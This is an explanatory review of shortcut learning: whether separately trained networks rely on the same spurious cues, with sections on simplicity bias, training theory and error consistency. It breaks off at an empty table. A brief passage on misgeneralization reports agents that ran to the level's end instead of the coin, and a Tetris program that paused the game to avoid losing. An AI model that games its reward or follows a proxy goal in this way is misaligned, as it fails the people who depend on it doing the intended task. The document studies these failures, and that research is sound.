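# Convergent shortcut features: whether independently trained models learn the same spurious cues, and what that predicts

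## What a shortcut feature is and what it means for two models to share one

In machine learning, a shortcut feature is a property of the input that predicts the right answer in the training data but stops predicting it when conditions change. The usual example is a neural network trained to recognise cows in photographs. The network turns an image into an answer through layers of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers show it thousands of labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the answers match the labels. If nearly all the cows in those pictures stand on grass, the network can score well by detecting grass. Grass is then a shortcut feature, which many researchers call a "spurious feature". The animal's shape is the core feature, meaning the one that defines the intended task, and it still predicts "cow" on a beach or in a barn.

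The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, who argued that many failures with different names were symptoms of one problem. Their examples include a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the X-ray, and a language model that did better than chance at choosing the correct argument by detecting the word "not".

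The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). In the paper, a commercial image tagger correctly labelled a cow on an alpine pasture, but for a cow on a beach it returned "water", "beach" and "seashore" and no cow. The paper also measured the effect on pictures from 20 fixed wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. A classifier mislabelled 19% of the images from sites it had trained on and 41% of those from new sites. The mix of species was similar at both, which suggests that the extra errors came from differences in scenery, light and camera type. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, so the rate at new sites was still more than double.

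### Why an ordinary test does not reveal a shortcut

Developers normally test a trained model on a random part of the data held back from training. The held-back pictures come from the same photographers and pastures as the training pictures, so grass predicts cows there too, and a grass detector scores as well as a cow detector. Only a test set built differently, with cows on beaches and meadows without cows, can distinguish the two detectors.

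Geirhos and colleagues built a miniature case. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve both the training set and a held-back set: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network had gone by location, and when the researchers broke the link between location and category its accuracy fell to chance. Nothing in the training data marks shape as the right rule. People favour it because they bring an idea of the task that the labels do not contain. (Researchers call this situation, in which the data fit several rules equally well, underspecification.)

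A formal definition has proved harder to pin down. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still lacks an agreed one. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) offers a compact version. It splits the input into a core part *c* and a spurious part *s*, and compares the training data with the data the model meets in use. For the right answer *y*, the condition amounts to this:

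P_train(y | c, s) ≠ P_train(y | c), but P_use(y | c, s) = P_use(y | c)

In other words, the spurious part carries information about the label during training that the core part lacks, but carries none in use. This definition fits cases where the core feature is noisy, such as blurred photographs in which grass helps identify the cow. It does not fit the cow pictures if shape alone determines the label, because grass then adds no information even in training, but a network may still rely on it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) avoids this problem by defining a correlation as spurious if it links the label to a feature irrelevant to the task, however strong the correlation is. That definition requires someone to specify the task. If the task were to sort photographs by habitat, grass would be the core feature and the cow would be irrelevant.

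### Shared errors, shared encoding and shared reliance

Suppose two models, trained separately, both miss the cow on the beach. It is tempting to say that they have learned the same shortcut, but that could mean any of three things:

- **Shared errors:** the models are wrong on the same items. Checking this takes only their answers.
- **Shared encoding:** a researcher can read the same feature out of both models' activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the feature from the activations.
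- **Shared reliance:** changing the feature changes the output of both models. Checking this takes an intervention, such as replacing the grass with sand and leaving the cow alone.

A toy case shows that two models can encode the same features but rely on different ones. Models A and B both compute two values from each photograph, one for grass and one for cow shape. Each value is +1 if the feature is present and −1 if it is absent. Model A gives grass a weight of 0.9 and shape a weight of 0.1, and model B swaps these weights. Each model adds its weighted values and answers "cow" if the sum is positive.

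| Photograph | Grass | Cow shape | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on a pasture | +1 | +1 | +1.0 (cow) | +1.0 (cow) |
| Empty street | −1 | −1 | −1.0 (no cow) | −1.0 (no cow) |
| Cow on a beach | −1 | +1 | −0.8 (no cow) | +0.8 (cow) |
| Empty meadow | +1 | −1 | +0.8 (cow) | −0.8 (no cow) |

If the training data contain only pastures with cows and streets without them, both models correctly classify every training image and every held-out image from the same data. A probe detects grass and shape in both models, and a score comparing their internal values would show no difference. They still disagree about a cow on a beach and a meadow without cows, because one relies on grass and the other on shape.

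Shared errors don't always mean a shared shortcut either. If Model C identifies cows by fences, which pastures have and beaches lack, it misses the cow on the beach just as Model A does. But adding grass under the cow corrects only Model A's error. Two models may also fail on the same picture because it is blurred or mislabeled, with no shortcut involved.

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that models with similar outputs can have dissimilar activations, and that models that agree on easy inputs may disagree on unusual ones. They add that if outputs differ, the activations must also differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. In Models A and B, the final layer does account for the whole difference.

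Real networks can be much like Model A. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on a version of Waterbirds, a set of images that combine cut-out birds with land or water backgrounds. In this version, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. On test images that also included mismatched pairs, the network's accuracy in the worst-scoring group was 38.4%. Replacing the test backgrounds with plain grey, without retraining the network, raised that accuracy to 94%, compared with 95.5% for a network trained on grey backgrounds. The first network had therefore encoded the birds but relied mostly on the background. Retraining only its last layer, on a small set in which background no longer predicted the bird, greatly improved its accuracy on the mismatched pairs.

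Pretraining on ImageNet, a large general photo collection, may have supplied this network's bird features, but the team found much the same in smaller networks trained from scratch on composite images, except on one set where the shortcut was perfect in training and the core feature was far more complex. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Konstantinov (2025) found that in vision networks trained on skewed data, the shallow layers mostly contributed to encoding the spurious feature, while the deep layers mostly contributed to forgetting the core one. A network that relies on a shortcut may therefore hold the core feature intact, or only a degraded version of it.

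The same gap appears in networks that process text. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports controlled tests in which probes recovered, with high accuracy, a property the task did not need. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained very small transformers (the design behind today's language models) to close nested brackets. A probe could recover the depth of nesting from the activations, but deleting the directions that encoded depth had almost no effect on performance. Blocking a single link, from the closing bracket back to its matching opener, cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points.

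Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a milder version in a full-sized language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They took a probe for truthfulness and broke the model's activations into 16,384 candidate features. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 that most affected the model's answer. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's true-or-false answer in 13 to 27% of cases, while deleting the same number of features that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped it in 6%. Finding the same feature in ten models with a probe therefore doesn't by itself show that the models rely on it.

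*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest definition of shared reliance. Under its yes-or-no test, two models are mechanistically similar if the same set of changes to the input leaves the performance of both intact. If randomising the background lowers one cow detector's accuracy but not the other's, the two use different mechanisms, regardless of their scores on ordinary photographs.

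Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, instead use a graded score that compares how closely a model's answers follow the shortcut feature with how closely they follow the core one. They then subtract the score of a statistically optimal classifier, because even the best possible classifier may rely slightly on the shortcut when both features are imperfect and correlated. They treat the excess as bias and trace it partly to a feature's availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it.

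### Degrees of independence

Agreement between two models is informative only so far as they could have come out differently, and "independently trained" covers several degrees of that.

The smallest change between training runs is a new random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and, usually, the order in which it sees the data. If ten networks trained with different seeds all rely on grass as a cue, the cause is the training recipe rather than luck, but we still don't know which part of the recipe is responsible.

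A new architecture changes how the layers work and can remove a shortcut altogether. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have used location to tell stars from moons, because it applies the same small filters everywhere in an image. If models with different architectures learned the same cue, that would show that learning it does not depend on one design.

The training objective is the score that training pushes the network to improve, such as how well it names the object in a picture or matches pictures with captions. If networks trained on each of these objectives rely on grass, then grass is useful for more than one kind of task. Existing models that differ only in their objective are hard to find, though. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) sorts 64 vision models by objective, architecture, training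 data and size, and notes that these attributes often vary together.

Whether a spurious correlation recurs in new data depends largely on where it came from. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes world-induced correlations from sampling-induced ones. Cows stand on grass, so almost any collection of cow photographs will repeat that pattern, whereas a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of one collection. If models trained on separately gathered data share a shortcut, it probably comes from the world or from a habit the collectors shared. Taking a new sample from the same source can't show which.

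Models from different developers may differ rather little in practice. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that sharing a company or an architecture was associated with more agreement on wrong answers, but that accurate models' errors correlated strongly even when the models shared neither. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might resemble one another because they train on overlapping parts of the public internet, receive similar training from human feedback, and are all transformers. Agreement across developers matters most to someone who wants independent opinions from several products. It is also the hardest kind of agreement to explain, because outsiders rarely know what the companies' training data contain.

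Models from different companies can also lack independence because of how developers build them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages. In pretraining, a model learns general patterns from a large, varied body of data and becomes a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into, say, a chat assistant. It combines fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset, with reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Two assistants built on the same base model are independent only in their later stages. Distillation, where a developer trains one model on another's outputs, also reduces independence, though less visibly. A shortcut could then pass from one company's model to another's, rather than each model learning it separately.

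### When misgeneralization counts as a shortcut

Agents can have the same problem as the cow detector, and in agents it is called misgeneralization. Here the term means behaving competently in a new situation but following a rule other than the intended one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin, across several random seeds. The agents relied on the right-hand end as the cow detector relies on grass. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

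Many failures under new conditions don't involve a shortcut. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside an expert partner. When paired with a partner that takes the wrong order, the agent keeps following and accumulates penalties. This failure is shortcut-like, because the partner's path predicted reward in training and the agent still navigates skilfully by it. When the agent's view is flipped upside down, however, it simply breaks down and gets stuck in one place.

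They also exclude cases in which the reward itself was faulty. Geirhos and colleagues include such cases, giving the example of a Tetris program that paused the game to avoid losing. The narrower usage is more useful for comparing models. A cue that the reward wrongly reinforces still predicts reward well under new conditions, so it is a different problem from a cue that only happened to accompany success.

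Misgeneralization is shortcut-like if someone can identify a cue, show that it correlated with success in training, and show that moving it redirects the behaviour. Identifying the cue can be difficult. The CoinRun agents might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than simply moving right, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to support the second explanation.

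The first question is whether models that differ in random seed, design, training objective, data or developer come to rely on the same shortcuts. The second is whether, if they do, seeing one model fail on beach images lets us predict where another will fail.

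## Why networks prefer some shortcuts over others

If cow detectors trained with different random seeds all rely on grass, one possible explanation is the learning procedure they share. Nearly all neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the error, shifts every weight a small step to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. If gradient descent picks up some kinds of feature sooner than others, regardless of the starting weights, separately trained networks should tend towards the same shortcuts. Otherwise, the choice between two equally good cues would depend on chance, and networks would often rely on different ones.

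In experiments, networks tend strongly to rely on the simplest feature that fits the labels, which researchers call simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an extreme form in data where one simple feature and several complex ones all predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling the complex features at test time left the networks' score at 1.00 (perfect classification), while scrambling only the simple feature lowered it to about 0.5, the level of guessing. Comparing these scores shows which features the networks relied on, not just which they encoded. The result held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks.

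However, "simple" is hard to define. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists several rival definitions, including the number of straight pieces in the boundary between classes, the number of parameters a model needs to learn the feature, and how easily a probe can read the feature from an untrained network. Paren expects these measures to agree in most practical cases, but the choice still matters for prediction. If "simple" just means "whatever networks learn first", simplicity bias is true by definition and can't be used to predict anything, so a useful measure must be independent of the trained network's behaviour.

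### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues replace simplicity with two properties that an experimenter can set separately. In their artificial datasets, each example has a label *y*, either +1 or −1, and two underlying numbers, *z_s* for the shortcut feature and *z_c* for the core feature. The predictivity of a feature is the probability that its sign matches the label:

ρ = Pr(y = sign(z))

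A predictivity of 0.5 makes a feature useless on its own, and 1 makes it perfect. Availability, or ease of extraction, has no single formula, but the researchers control it in two ways. The network receives 100 input numbers that mix the two features, and *amplification* sets how strongly each feature contributes to the mix:

contribution = α × w × z

Here α is the amplification and *w* is a random direction in the input space. A background that fills most of a photograph has high amplification, as does a cue that appears in many places. The other control, *nesting*, is how many layers of a random nonlinear network scramble the feature before it is mixed into the input. More layers make the feature harder to recover.

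One experiment fixed the core feature's predictivity at 0.9 and varied the shortcut's predictivity and amplification. When both features were equally predictive, networks favoured the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they favoured the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature.

This bias depended on the network being nonlinear. Linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, stayed close to the statistically optimal classifier. Adding one hidden layer of nonlinear units created a clear bias towards the available feature, and extra depth increased it. The effect appeared with both unit types tested: ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, and tanh, which squashes its input along an S-shaped curve.

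Hermann and colleagues also derived how the two properties trade off in a very wide network with one hidden layer. A linear network responds equally to a rescaling of either feature. A ReLU network is more sensitive to the shortcut if

α_s × μ_s > α_c × μ_c

where μ is the distance of each class's average from the dividing line, which increases with predictivity. By their conversion, predictivities of 0.9 and 0.8 correspond to values of μ of about 1.28 and 0.84. The 80% shortcut should therefore win once its amplification is more than about 1.5 times that of the 90% core feature. The derivation replaces the ReLU calculation with a quadratic approximation and assumes little spread within each class, so it is a better guide to the direction of the bias than to its size.

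Image networks behaved similarly. The team trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. The network favoured the larger object, even when its colour was less predictive. On Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds pasted onto land or water, making the background more predictive lowered accuracy on pictures with mismatched birds and backgrounds far more than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background and making the background greyscale each improved that accuracy. Backgrounds cover much of the frame in most photographs, so networks trained on different photo collections face a similar imbalance.

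### The ranking of colour, shape and texture

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested whether an untrained network already shows some sign of which feature it will favour. They generated 100,000 "Trifeature" images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, at a random position and angle. They used two convolutional networks, the early AlexNet and the much deeper ResNet-50.

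An untrained network already encodes something about its input, because random weights respond differently to a red shape and a blue one. Probes fitted to the upper-layer activations of two untrained architectures read colour most accurately, then shape, then texture. They read colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and all three features with better than chance accuracy.

They then trained the networks on images in which two features were perfectly correlated. For example, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange, so a network could learn the labels from colour, shape or both. After training, probes decoded colour much better than shape. When shape and texture were paired, probes decoded shape better than texture. The ranking was the same in both architectures and matched the ranking in the untrained networks. Training sometimes made the less decodable feature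 harder to decode than it had been before. In AlexNet, training on matched colour and shape partly erased shape, although shape predicted the label perfectly.

This is the pattern we would expect if convergence comes from gradient training rather than chance in one model. Probes measure what a network encodes, though, so the image experiments don't show directly which feature the networks relied on. AlexNet and ResNet-50 are also both convolutional. The ranking of colour, shape and texture is specific to these images, because networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture rather than shape, which reverses part of the order.

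A second experiment, by Hermann and Lampinen, did measure reliance. They trained a small fully connected network on strings of 32 binary digits. Half of the digits carried an easy feature, which a single layer of weights could extract. The other half carried a hard feature based on XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did. To measure reliance on one feature, they tested the network on data where the other was uninformative. When the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the hard feature, even though the hard feature was more predictive.

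Networks trained to recognise easier features also had more similar internal representations. To compare two networks, the researchers measured how differently each one responded to every pair of images, then correlated the two sets of differences. Two networks trained to recognise shape scored 0.624 on this measure of representational similarity, while two trained to recognise texture scored 0.408. Two untrained networks scored 0.619, so learning texture, the hardest feature, made networks less alike. The task affected these scores much more than the architecture did.

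If this pattern carries over to shortcuts, easy shortcuts are more likely to be shared because networks use them more often and encode them more similarly. The same pattern can make a similarity score misleading. A network trained to output both the easy and the hard binary feature scored as very similar to one trained on the easy feature alone, so a high score may reflect one shared easy feature and hide other differences.

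### Why easy features dominate

In those experiments, a network could ignore the hard feature and still do well. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) instead trained networks to report several unrelated features through separate outputs, so each network had to learn all of them. In the simplest case, the easy feature was the value of one input and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly, yet the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in its last hidden layer. The easy feature's share kept growing while the network was still learning the hard feature.

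The researchers traced the gap to two causes. First, networks learn the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much later. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Second, a network can compute a hard feature in more ways. It can compute XOR as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and the two methods leave different patterns in the activations. A linear feature has essentially one simple method. Counting every pattern that could contribute to the hard feature did not close the gap by itself either. The gap disappeared when the researchers combined this count with training on the hard feature first.

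The variety of methods may also explain why networks trained on texture resembled each other less than networks trained on shape. If a feature can be computed in many ways, networks trained from different seeds can learn different methods.

Lampinen and colleagues found broadly similar biases in transformers near the output, but they also found exceptions. Some combinations of optimizer and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) produced a slight bias towards the hard feature. Residual networks, in which each block adds its input back to its output, reversed the bias in one image task by encoding shape more strongly than colour, although they still learned colour fastest. A feature's strength inside a trained network is therefore a doubtful guide to how easily the network learned it.

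### A worked example

A small calculation shows how the data can lead every network to the same shortcut. Suppose the label is the product of two inputs, *x₁* and *x₂*, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The label is +1 when the inputs match and −1 when they differ, which is the XOR problem in another notation. A third input is a cue that agrees with the label 80% of the time.

For values of +1 and −1 that are equally common, the correlation between an input and the label is the average of their product. The cue gives +1 in 80% of cases and −1 in the other 20%, so its correlation is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. For the other two inputs, the positive and negative cases cancel:

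| x₁ | x₂ | Label (x₁ × x₂) | x₁ × label | x₂ × label | Cue × label, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0.6 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0.6 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0.6 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0.6 |
| **Average** | | | **0** | **0** | **0.6** |

If a linear model's weights all start at zero and it is trained with the logistic loss, a standard measure of classification error, the first step of gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to that input's correlation with the label. The cue's weight therefore rises, and the other two stay at zero. The random seed doesn't affect this, because the correlations are properties of the data. In a real sample, the other two inputs' correlations would be small random numbers rather than zero, but with 1,000 examples they would typically be around 0.03, a twentieth of the cue's correlation.

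A linear model can't learn the product, because no weighted sum of *x₁* and *x₂* correlates with it. A network with a hidden layer can, because a ReLU unit that adds the two inputs outputs 2 when both are +1 and 0 otherwise, and that output correlates with the label. But the correlation is strong only if the unit combines those two inputs and largely ignores the rest. Units with random starting weights do this only weakly, so the signal for the product starts weak and depends more on the seed.

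A network that used only the cue would be right 80% of the time, while one that learned the product would be right every time. The network learns the cue first, and whether it eventually switches to the product depends on what happens in the rest of training.

### A proof for two-layer networks

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses this problem in a larger setting. Each example has *d* inputs of +1 or −1. The label is the XOR of two of them, a third is a cue that disagrees with the label in a fraction λ of examples, and the rest are noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both layers of weights, estimating each step from a small batch of new examples.

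Early in training, when the network's outputs are close to zero, the cue's weight in each hidden unit grows at a rate proportional to ½ − λ. For the 80% cue, λ is 0.2, so this factor is 0.3, half the correlation in the worked example. The growth compounds because larger weights lead to larger steps. Growth also compounds for the XOR feature's weights, but they grow more slowly at first by a factor of about √d, which is 100 with 10,000 inputs.

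Later the network becomes confident on the majority of examples, where the cue is right, and those examples then produce almost no gradient. The XOR feature would have to grow from the examples where the cue is wrong, and if the cue is strong enough, there are too few of them to make it grow much. The cue's weight keeps rising slowly, and the XOR feature stays close to its starting size.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as *d* grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the cue is right and 0% on examples where it is wrong. This happens even with enough training to learn XOR if the cue were absent, up to small factors in one version of the result. The theorem holds with a probability that approaches 1 over the random starting weights and data, so in this setting almost every training run ends with the same shortcut.

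The full theorem requires λ to shrink towards zero faster than 1/log *d* as the number of inputs, *d*, grows. It therefore covers only cues that are almost always right, which excludes an 80% cue. For a cue with a fixed error rate, the early part of the proof still holds, so the network still learns the cue first. But in simulations with 100 inputs and sufficiently large λ, some hidden units later switched to the XOR feature while others kept the cue, and the network came to classify both groups of examples correctly.

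For an idealised single unit, the researchers calculated how fast the XOR feature grows once the cue has levelled off:

R(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ) × log((1 − λ)/λ)

This gives about 0.44 for an 80% cue and 0.09 for a 99% cue, so the core feature catches up roughly five times more slowly when the cue is nearly perfect. A moderate shortcut may therefore be common to all networks early in training and disappear from those trained longer, so two developers who stop at different points could get different results from the same data.

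Hermann and Lampinen's network, by contrast, still preferred a feature that predicted the label 80% of the time at the end of training, over a harder feature that was right 90% of the time. The harder feature's errors and the repeated training on only 256 examples may both have weakened the pressure to switch.

The theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer, binary inputs, a single core feature and a single cue. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that extending it to even three layers would be difficult. Large language models, by contrast, have many layers and learn from data with many overlapping cues, some of which may compete with each other.

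### Shortcuts as leading eigenfunctions

Another line of theory models training less realistically but gives a more general account of what networks learn first. It uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures, for each pair of inputs, how much a small training step on one would change the network's output for the other. If a network responds similarly to all grassy scenes, then correcting its answer for one photo of a cow on grass also changes its answers for other grassy scenes, with or without cows.

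The kernel makes it possible to split the pattern of correct answers into components that the network learns independently. These components are the kernel's eigenfunctions, and each has an eigenvalue that sets how fast the network learns it. With a squared-error loss, the error remaining in a component after training time *t* is

remaining error = initial error × e^(−ηκt)

where κ is the eigenvalue and η is the learning rate. Suppose that the component for grass has an eigenvalue ten times that of the component for cow shape. By the time training has removed 99% of the error in the grass component, it has removed only 37% of the error in the shape component.

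In the idealised case of an infinitely wide network, the kernel stays fixed throughout training and does not depend on the network's random initial weights. The architecture and the data then determine the order of learning, so it is the same for every seed. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) notes that the kernels of commonly used architectures have strong simplicity biases.

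Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, apply the idea to shortcuts in data where some groups are much larger than others. Most waterbirds appear over water, for instance, and only a few over land. They model each group as a cluster of points and study linear networks. Directions that point towards the larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. Those directions also keep more influence after training. If the clusters lie in perpendicular directions, the size of the final weight for each one is

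weight = πm / (v + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, *m* is the distance of its centre from zero, and *v* is the average variance within clusters. With *m* = 1 and *v* = 1, a cluster holding 90% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one holding 10% gets 0.09. If the points are tightly packed, with *v* = 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91. An imbalance between groups thus has a lasting effect mainly when the examples within each group vary a lot, as photographs do.

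Hermann and colleagues found linear models nearly unbiased, which appears to contradict this result, but the two teams studied different causes. Hermann and colleagues varied how strongly a feature appears in the input, and their theory assumed little variation within classes. Lim and colleagues varied how many examples contain the shortcut and allowed large variation within classes. The teams also measured bias differently. Hermann and colleagues subtract the reliance that an optimal classifier would have. A linear network that gives more weight to a larger group may only be finding the best linear fit, though it can still fail when the proportions change.

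To test the account on a realistic network, Lim and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet-18 and measured how closely different sets of labels aligned with the leading eigenfunctions of its kernel. On Waterbirds and the celebrity-face dataset CelebA, shortcut labels aligned better than the true ones. However, the team chose the shortcut labels by looking at the trained network's predictions, so the result shows that the labels a network prefers rank high in its kernel, but not that the kernel could have identified them in advance. A separate test avoided this problem by using handwritten digits with a patch in the corner as the shortcut. Enlarging the patch from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels increased its alignment with the kernel of a small ReLU network. It is less clear whether such scores can rank real features before training, and Lim and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may miss a shortcut when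 a stronger one is present.

Real networks have finite width, and their kernels change during training. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) proposes a rule for how they change: each layer comes to amplify the parts of its input that most affect the network's output. The paper proves the rule for some restricted forms of training. In ordinary training on 121 classification tasks, the predicted and actual structure of the weights had a median correlation above 0.85. The rule implies a feedback loop in which the network amplifies the cues that most affect its output early in training, and this increases their effect further.

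In one of the paper's examples, a network trained to detect lipstick in CelebA reached 90.8% accuracy, but according to the rule, it relied on the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test image with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2. The rule and these tests concern fully connected networks, so they do not establish that transformers work the same way.

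### Simplicity bias in transformers

The evidence closest to current language models comes from experiments on transformers. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites earlier work in which transformers were more biased towards simple functions than LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences. Paren found a stronger simplicity bias in transformers than in plain fully connected networks, although the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters. The optimizer also affects the strength of the bias. According to *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026), the optimizer SAM learns different directions in the data more evenly than ordinary gradient descent. Models with different architectures or optimizers can therefore learn different shortcuts even if they all prefer simple features.

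A more capable model can rely on an easy cue more heavily than a simple one does. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) examines a widely used collection of real and fake news in which the publisher's style predicts the label. A pretrained transformer could in principle have used the articles' content, but it fitted the publisher's style even more closely than a simple linear model did. When style stopped predicting the label, the transformer lost 2.5 times as much average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks articles, as the linear model. The training data had no true and false articles from the same publisher, so training didn't reward checking the facts over recognising the source.

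## Whether different models make the same mistakes

If gradient descent favours the same easy cues in every network, separately trained models should fail on the same inputs. This is the easiest prediction to check, and researchers can do so even on commercial products whose weights and training data are secret. The result is hard to interpret, though, because models can make the same error without sharing a shortcut, as the cow detectors showed.

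### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Two accurate models agree on most items, whatever they have learned, because both are usually right. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) therefore proposed error consistency, which measures only the agreement that the models' accuracies don't explain. They adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a statistic social scientists use to compare human raters.

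The first step is to find the observed agreement, *c_obs*, which is the share of items that both models get right or both get wrong. The second is to work out how often two models with accuracies *p₁* and *p₂* would agree if their errors were unrelated:

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency is the excess agreement as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

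A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than expected by chance, 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same items, and a negative score means they tend to fail on different items.

Suppose two models are each 95% accurate. By chance, they would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of items. If they actually agree on 97%, then κ = (0.97 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.68. The 6.5-point difference in agreement looks small, but it reflects a large overlap in errors. On a test of 1,000 items, each model makes 50 errors, and they share 35 of them, compared with the two or three they would share if their errors were unrelated.

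The maximum possible κ is lower when two models differ in accuracy. If one model is right 80% of the time and the other 40%, they can both be right or both be wrong on at most 60% of items, against 44% expected by chance. κ therefore can't exceed about 0.29, even if the weaker model makes every error the stronger one makes. A low κ between a strong model and a weak one may reflect the gap in accuracy.

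Geirhos and his co-authors say that consistent errors are necessary, but not sufficient, for two systems to share a strategy. They give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting programs that work differently but always return the same list.

### Image classifiers agree with each other more than people do

The 2020 experiments compared how ten people and 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet sorted altered pictures into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. The pictures included line drawings, black silhouettes and "cue conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin.

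In all three sets, pairs of networks agreed with each other more than pairs of people did. On the cue conflict images, the average agreement score between people was 0.33. The standard network ResNet-50 scored 0.07 with people but 0.71 with CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections that is modelled on the primate visual system. On the line drawings, the highest score was 0.79, between ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which has more layers and connects them differently.

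Those networks had all learned from the same labelled photographs, and nearly all were plain convolutional designs. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people, who made 85,120 judgements, on 17 sets of altered images. The models included vision transformers and self-supervised networks, which learn image features without labels. Others were trained adversarially, on images altered to fool the network. A few had learned from hundreds of millions of pictures instead of ImageNet's 1.3 million.

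On sketches, most of the models made highly consistent errors and formed a single cluster, separate from people, whatever their architecture or training objective. The self-supervised result is notable because those networks learned their features from a different kind of task, although they still learned from ImageNet pictures, and their final layer was trained on ImageNet labels.

These older results come from models far behind those of late 2026. They remain useful because researchers could train image networks repeatedly and change one factor at a time, which outsiders can't do with today's largest language models.

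### The hypothesis that shared data supply shared shortcuts

Geirhos and colleagues suggested that the models clustered because they had found the same shortcuts in the same data. Any network flexible enough to exploit a shortcut would do so, including a more flexible design such as a transformer. They therefore predicted that changing the training data would make two networks' mistakes differ more than changing the architecture would. They also predicted that a standard network would agree more with a flexible model than with one too restricted to use the same cues.

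They tested the first prediction by comparing ResNet-50 with VGG-16, a different convolutional design trained on the same photographs, and with a second ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet. That dataset repaints each photograph in the style of a painting, which removes the original texture and leaves the object's shape. For the second prediction, they compared ResNet-50 with a small vision transformer, ViT-S, and with BagNet-9, which can only add up evidence from tiny patches of the image. The scores are error consistencies:

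| ResNet-50 compared with | Sketch | Stylized | Edges | Silhouette | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
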